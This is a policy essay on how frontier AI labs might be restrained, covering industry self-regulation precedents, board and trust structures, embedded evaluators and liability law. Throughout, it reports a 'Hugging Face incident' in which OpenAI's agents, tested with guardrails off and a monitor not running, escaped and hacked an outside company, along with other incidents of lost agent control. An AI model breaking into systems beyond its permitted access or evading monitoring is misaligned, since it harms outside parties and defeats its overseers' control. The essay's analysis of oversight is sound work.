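AI companies are still making new voluntary commitments. At the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Labs have now endorsed so many sets of principles that a new signature gives little indication of what they will do differently.

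### Chemicals: self-regulation without penalties

Older industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to measure its effects. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required every member company to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that ignored them.

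Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members of the association tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same business when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards.

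King and Lenox attributed members' slow improvement to opportunism. Without penalties, a company with a poor record could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others. But companies chose whether to join, so members might have improved slowly for some other reason. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution, weighted by harm, than comparable plants.

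In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and frightens people about the whole industry, while steady pollution mostly harms neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep promises about failures that embarrass them in front of customers and neglect harms to other people. The low scores for protecting model weights do not fit this pattern, because a lab loses a great deal if someone steals its model, but those scores may reflect secrecy rather than weak protection.

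King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. AI researchers have no comparable figures. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so they could not tell whether a company had neglected safety work or had done it without disclosing it. Even supporters of self-regulation have a reason to want one enforceable rule that makes companies report the same facts in the same form, because without it nobody can show that self-regulation works.

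### Nuclear power: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators did much better. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO has shared the grades at meetings of the industry's chief executives, and the operators' mutual insurer has taken them into account when setting premiums.

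Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied how INPO and the commission worked together in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, which gave each of them a reason to care about the worst-run plants. This was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO and the rest of the industry then put pressure on the owner's directors, and its top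 executives had left within about a year. Rees compared the commission to a gorilla in the closet, because INPO rarely had to call on it but could not have done without it.

Inspectors from both bodies missed damage to the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Musk's proposal that competing labs review one another's models resembles INPO's use of staff from other plants. But most nuclear operators of the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing by helping one another, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's test environment would be studying a rival's secrets. It is also unclear whether an incident at one lab would hurt the others. After the Hugging Face incident, the other labs kept training and selling their models, and OpenAI was soon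 preparing new releases. The committee that Trump promised for the accord could take on INPO's role if it had expert inspectors and chief executives had to answer to one another for the results. It would also need the backing of a regulator that could order a lab to stop if the lab behaved like the owner of Peach Bottom.

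## Whether boards and company structure can restrain an AI chief executive

An AI lab's directors can dismiss its chief executive, as could the directors of the company that owned the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Responsibility here rests mainly with the company, and it does little to restrain the chief executive if nobody inside the company would ever overrule them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as most large American corporations are. Under Delaware law, a majority of the directors can normally dismiss the chief executive at any time without giving a reason. A contract may entitle the executive to severance pay but not to the job. However, shareholders usually elect the directors, so a chief executive with enough votes can replace the people meant to supervise them.

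### What directors owe the company

Directors and senior officers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. They must inform themselves before they decide and act in good faith. If they do both and have no conflict of interest, courts apply the business judgment rule, which means they presume the decision was proper and refuse to second-guess it, even if the result was disastrous.

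The business judgment rule protects cautious decisions as well as risky ones. Directors who studied a model and blocked its release, giving up a year's profits, would very probably win a shareholder lawsuit. An executive who claims that the law forces a company to put profit before safety is therefore mostly wrong. But the directors would probably also win if they had released the model after studying it.

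Delaware judges are stricter with directors who made no effort to detect lawbreaking. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, which arose from a healthcare company's illegal payments to doctors, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings lawbreaking to their attention. They can be liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignore what they learn from it. The judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

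Suing directors for failing to oversee their company became somewhat easier after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell made little except ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and managers had not told the board about years of worrying test results. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical". In 2021 a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes.

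A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment, and the judge held that officers must watch for trouble in the part of the business they run. A chief executive runs the whole company, so this ruling comes closest to making an AI executive personally answerable for ignoring a warning. No one was penalized, because the judge dismissed the whole suit weeks later after finding that the directors had responded to the problem.

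The Hugging Face incident shows how the duty might apply to a lab. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, used OpenAI's own disclosures to set out the sequence of decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. The public does not know whether anyone told the directors. After *Marchand*, a court would ask whether OpenAI had a reliable way to tell them. OpenAI would have a better defence than Blue Bell because it has a board committee for safety.

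Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public could bring one. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty where the company broke no law. In 2009 one judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, reasoning that misjudging a business risk differs from tolerating illegal conduct.

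Meta's shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors had let the company violate a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. Without the order, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case. A director likewise has more to fear from ignoring a dangerous model if the law already forbids what the lab is doing with it, so Jensen Huang's opposition to new laws weakens the corporate responsibility that might replace them.

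### Who pays when directors lose

Even successful suits seldom cost a director or officer any money. If they acted in good faith, a Delaware company can indemnify them by paying their legal bills and, in suits by outsiders, any damages. Its charter can also exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company usually cannot pay the settlement, since it would be paying itself, but its insurers can. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in the Boeing case.

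In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors who are not also managers, had paid from their own pockets. Directors still have reasons to avoid a lawsuit, including embarrassment and months of questioning, but a chief executive worth billions faces little financial risk from this part of the law.

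### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a company, and the directors' duty was to the charity's mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him and explained only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

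Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days after the board fired him. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

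The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous release. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the dispute was not about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old directors had acted within their authority, though Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. The directors lost despite having that authority, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

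The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Employees could easily side with a popular chief executive against an unexplained accusation. A board with evidence of a serious danger to show its staff might do better, especially at a lab where many people already worry about safety. But it would need to have that evidence before the crisis, from someone other than the chief executive.

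### OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, let the change go ahead in return for 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. Several bear directly on who can restrain the chief executive:

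- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.

- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, and within a year at least one more director must do the same.

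- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it needs, and report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

In May 2026, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. This is the best public evidence that anyone inside a frontier lab can hold back a model. Kolter also said the company had not pushed back, so nobody yet knows what would happen if Altman refused.

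The committee's independence is weaker than its powers. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so all the others would be enforcing the mission on a company they ran themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second such director. In July it had added two directors, but both sit on both boards and run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

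The campaigners have reasons to judge OpenAI harshly, and some of what they call missing may be private. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or said what counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the term covers only releases, the committee could have blocked a product but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the break-in, which is useful but comes after the decisions that mattered.

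### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They may put safety first but don't have to, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on safety questions. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

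The stronger check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors. They began with one seat of five, and their share was set to rise to a majority as time passed and the company raised money. The trustees can therefore make Dario Amodei answer to a board majority that doesn't depend on him or the investors for its seats.

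Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto over releases. If trustees thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had chosen, and the model might be released before they succeeded. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the arrangement went wrong, but it also makes the trust less secure when shareholders are unhappy.

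There is no public evidence that Anthropic's board or trust has overruled Amodei. Management made the decisions to hold back Claude Mythos and to delay pretraining. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, neither body publicly objected. The directors may agree with Amodei, or they may have changed decisions in private. But Anthropic's structure has never had to restrain its chief executive in public, and OpenAI's worked badly the one time it was used that way.

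### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls roughly 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The board has the formal power to dismiss him as chief executive, or to refuse to approve a model under the safety role he announced for it in August, but he could then replace the directors. The only step they can take that he cannot reverse is to resign and say why.

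There is no public case of Meta's board stopping a release against Zuckerberg's wishes. Zuckerberg described the Muse delay as the company's decision to take more time. Altman can say that investors and staff might revolt if OpenAI slowed down, as they did in 2023 over a different issue. Zuckerberg cannot make the same excuse about investors, because his voting control means that Meta's shareholders can sell their shares but cannot remove him for being too careful. Huang's claim that executives control what they launch is truer of Zuckerberg than of most lab leaders, so Meta's caution depends more on one person's judgment.

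| | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | Has anyone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the board by dismissing Altman | The committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance | Nearly the same directors on both boards |
| Anthropic | The board, whose members the trust helps to choose | No public case | The trust can act only through directors |
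| Meta | The board, on paper | No public case | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |

### The pull of the stock market

When a lab lists on the stock market, it gains many new owners who bought shares to make money, and its executives and staff have a share price to watch every day. In September, ABC News counted Anthropic's and OpenAI's race towards "potentially record-breaking public offerings" among the obstacles to a slowdown. Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November, while OpenAI held off.

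By postponing its stock market listing, OpenAI avoids having to promise investors rapid growth while it repairs its test environments. The group Not For Private Gain cites reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner, and wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its power over directors and the committee its power over releases. The agreements with the attorneys general should preserve both powers, but a listing would bring in thousands of shareholders with a reason to want them interpreted narrowly.

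Private companies face financial pressure too. OpenAI was private in 2023, but the prospect of a share sale still gave its employees a strong reason to want Altman back. Anthropic's share price, however, rose on the day the company announced a delay.

Listing on a stock exchange can help people who want to hold directors to a public purpose. Shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need at least 2% of the shares to sue over the balance between profit and purpose, but in a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. If a lab were worth $1 trillion, listing would lower the minimum stake from $20 billion to $2 million, which many pension funds and some individuals could afford. They would still have trouble winning, because the usual legal protections for directors would apply.

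### What the embedded evaluators can see

A board can restrain an executive only over dangers it knows about, and it normally learns about them from the executive's own staff. Embedded evaluators could give it another source. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why older arrangements were inadequate. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped at a much earlier stage. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the finished model would not reveal gaps in those procedures. OpenAI has admitted that one of its main monitoring systems was not running on the evaluations in that incident.

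Under an arrangement Anthropic made public on 15 October, six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

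METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason when companies are competing. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

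OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them and the programme's rules. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

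OpenAI also tightly restricts assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That would discourage employees who might want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

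| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, six people | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | Scoped access for six people, for four months |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but may publish nothing about internal-only models | Two public reports |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive non-public information | It can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

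OpenAI can also ask for time before a report comes out. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI, but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers understand their models, looked a lot like contract work.

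Even these terms improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Five months later, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain its limits in public and publish unwelcome findings.

### Why evaluators can inform but not order

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that opinion, but Anthropic did not have to act on it. Anthropic delayed its next model later that month, though Amodei did not attribute the delay to METR.

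Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank that throws out its examiners must answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic would face only bad publicity for removing METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, since some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and it works from a building that hosts lab employees. To its credit, METR disclosed these ties itself, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

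Evaluators also lack an agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that a lab may have trained its models to do well on the usual tests. An auditor can check accounts against accounting rules, but a METR evaluator often has to rely on judgment. Cotra therefore wants labs to publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can argue about it. That is difficult when a lab redacts most of what its evaluator found informative.

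Evaluators will have more influence if their findings reach someone who can give orders. OpenAI has started to arrange this. Transluce will send all its findings, unredacted, to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, including those about internal models that the public will never see, and can also take complaints there. The committee can halt a release. If Altman objected, it would have an outsider's evidence to show the staff, which the 2023 board did not have. Anthropic's trustees could likewise use METR's unredacted findings when they choose directors. At Meta, the evidence would reach a board that Zuckerberg can replace, so an evaluator there would need to report to a regulator.

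## Whether existing liability law is enough

A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes even if one person controls the shareholder vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Jensen Huang expects that prospect to keep labs careful. According to TechSpot, he told Ezra Klein, "I mean, the liability's incredible," and mentioned both civil and criminal liability. This legal responsibility falls almost entirely on the company. It can prevent harm only if a lab expects, before it takes a risk, that it will have to pay if things go wrong.

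### What a claimant has to prove

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability, or liability for civil wrongs, that clearly applies to American AI developers. A claimant has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

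Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". But the claimant still has to show that people at the company were careless.

Negligence is hard to prove against an AI lab, because the lab holds the logs and a jury needs an expert to explain what a careful lab would have done. Many of the qualified experts used to work at the labs or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, suggests that if a model does something that would be a crime for a person, the behaviour alone should be enough for a jury to find the developer negligent. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, since that seldom happens unless somebody was careless.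 Judges could extend the inference to AI without waiting for a legislature.

Negligence law also leaves out much of the harm that agents are likely to do. It mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and compensates for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a badly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. If an agent breaks into a computer without harming it, the owner may have no trespass claim either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to treat unwanted emails as trespass because they had neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers. Victims of hacking can sue under computer crime statutes, but these generally require that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally.

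Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers harm that nobody could have predicted. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that it does not, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the lab had failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no lab that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable; the labs argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. His reply is weaker for tests than for releases, since a jury might hesitate to call a lab negligent for checking whether a model is dangerous.

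Product liability can be easier for the claimant, who has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. For some defects, the manufacturer is liable even if it took care. American state courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In the European Union, revised legislation that counts software as a product is due to apply from 9 December 2026. But product liability generally covers only products a company has put on the market, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test.

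Criminal recklessness is the hardest of the three to prove. Many American states define it as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone at the lab knew of the risk. They would also need a specific offence to charge. The federal computer crime statute covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. If an AI agent killed someone, prosecutors could consider manslaughter, but the penalty for a company can be tiny. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire, and the court fined it about $3.5 million.

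### Shavell's four conditions

Even if a claimant can prove all this, the lawsuit may do little to make companies careful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a danger better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

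Huang's best argument is that liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if companies understand their risks better than officials do. But nobody yet understands some of the worst risks, and the threat of lawsuits gives labs a reason not to investigate them, whereas a regulator could require that research. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's own safety research can be evidence to a jury that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages.

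Liability works badly when a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause. A chatbot's developer can easily compensate one user for bad advice, but no lab could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

The threat of a lawsuit also deters companies only if victims find out who harmed them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If any undisclosed incidents affected outsiders, those people may not know they have a claim. Some victims would also struggle to prove which model was used to harm them, particularly if criminals had used several.

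Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise every company all the time. This advantage is small for frontier AI, because there are only a few labs to supervise, and injuries from a single faulty model could lead to thousands of separate lawsuits, each with its own lawyers and experts.

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. A chatbot's bad advice resembles a typical accident, while a swarm of escaped agents resembles a serious hazard. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows that neither system alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape being sued or be unable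 to pay in full. Society generally does better by using both.

### An invented example: $1 trillion of harm and $100 billion to pay for it

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and one of its models has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $3 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society gains $7 billion if the company buys the precaution.

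The company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth. Its expected liability is 1% of that, or $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 billion on the precaution and skips it, even if every victim is certain to sue and win. A court would rightly call this negligent, but by then most of the victims would be collecting from a bankrupt company. Even one of the larger companies in the world can therefore be judgment-proof in the sense that matters for deterrence.

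A company worth more than $300 billion would buy the $3 billion precaution, because a 1% chance of losing its full value is an expected loss of more than $3 billion. This assumes that victims always win. If they had only a one-in-four chance of winning, even a company worth $1 trillion would have an expected liability of $2.5 billion and would skip the precaution. Some labs may be valuable enough for the threat of lawsuits to make them take precautions, but only if courts are also likely to hold them liable.

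Large companies do run out of money in this way. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 while facing wildfire claims that it estimated at more than $30 billion, and the fund set up for victims could not pay their claims in full. Ramakrishnan adds that a lab facing a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks, because it would have little more to lose by hurrying to build something valuable enough to save it.

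Some executives would take the precaution anyway out of self-restraint, but Huang's appeal to liability is supposed to work on companies whose executives lack that restraint.

### Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Weil has the most developed plan for repairing liability law. Part of it is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already treats blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes treating frontier AI development similarly, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges could in principle do this without a statute, though they normally reserve the category for uncommon activities, and AI is becoming very common.

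Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it does not help with the $1 trillion disaster, because the company still has only $100 billion to lose. It can even give the company less reason to take precautions than negligence does. Suppose the only precaution costs $600 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the company $500 million, half of its expected liability of $1 billion, so the company skips it. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution can expect to win in court even if the disaster happens, so the precaution saves the whole $1 billion. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason. He also worries that strict liability would discourage labs from releasing models that mostly benefit other people, such as those that help defenders find security flaws.

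Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents as a way to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. If a company caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would also charge it for that risk, so the company would have to pay while it was still solvent and its victims were still alive.

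In the $1 trillion example, suppose that skipping the $3 billion precaution also brings a 20% chance of a small accident. Punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would add $2 billion to the company's expected liability, bringing the total to $3 billion. Any larger award would make the precaution worth buying. But if the chance of a small accident were only 1%, taking everything the company owned would add just $1 billion, and the company would still skip the precaution. Weil accepts that his scheme would not work well if companies expect near misses to be rare.

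Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem too, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants courts to set high punitive damages only where preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. That is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate how closely the two risks are linked, which AI researchers themselves disagree about. Multibillion-dollar awards for near misses would also give labs a strong reason to hide them.

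Weil's punitive damages would require a large change in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident caused $10 million in damage, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation. Legislators might have to make the payment a fine instead.

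Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to what a company could pay in damages. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the lab and charge it less if it takes precautions. In the example, the precaution would save the company enough on premiums and liability to be worthwhile only if it had more than $200 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion. Natural disasters cost insurers worldwide about $140 billion in 2024, so insurers are unlikely to offer one lab that much. Smaller policies could still improve safety by making insurers check how labs test and monitor their models.

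| | Expected cost of skipping the $3 billion precaution | Does the company buy it? | Does this need new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with victims certain to win | $1 billion | No | No |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | No | Not necessarily, but judges would have to extend existing doctrine |
| Punitive damages above $10 billion for a near miss with a 20% chance | More than $3 billion | Yes | Yes |
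| Compulsory insurance of more than $200 billion | More than $3 billion | Yes | Yes |

The two remedies that change the company's decision both need new law, so Weil's work supports relying on liability but not Huang's claim that present law is sufficient. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and severely limits punitive damages. The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act would fill part of the gap.

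Weil and Ramakrishnan differ over how far a better liability system could replace regulation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that labs impose risks on other people. Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal the same year that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks that they are emerging and that no change to liability rules would be enough without independent checks before harm occurs. He would keep liability as a backstop in case regulators are incompetent or captured by the industry.

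### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in has tested Huang's advice to apply existing law. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI, but a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that LASST accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking California's computer crime law. LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from letting its agents enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

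LASST has two difficulties. First, the agents did not hack its computers, so it has to show that it lost money or property in some other way. It says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. Second, it has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, a requirement that the law against blaming the AI does not remove. LASST alleges that employees or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, and it points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the models' guardrails and give them tasks they could not solve as intended.

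California's own case is stronger because the state does not need to have suffered a loss. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation that included a subpoena. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth first.

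Bonta's suit is good evidence for part of Huang's claim, because it shows that officials can use old laws against a lab for an internal test that injured nobody. The investigation also uncovered incidents the public did not know about. But the suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and nobody knows yet whether it will succeed. California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. If a case over a frontier model took even a quarter as long, the model would probably be retired before the case ended.

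The fine could be very small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct, which could cost it much more.

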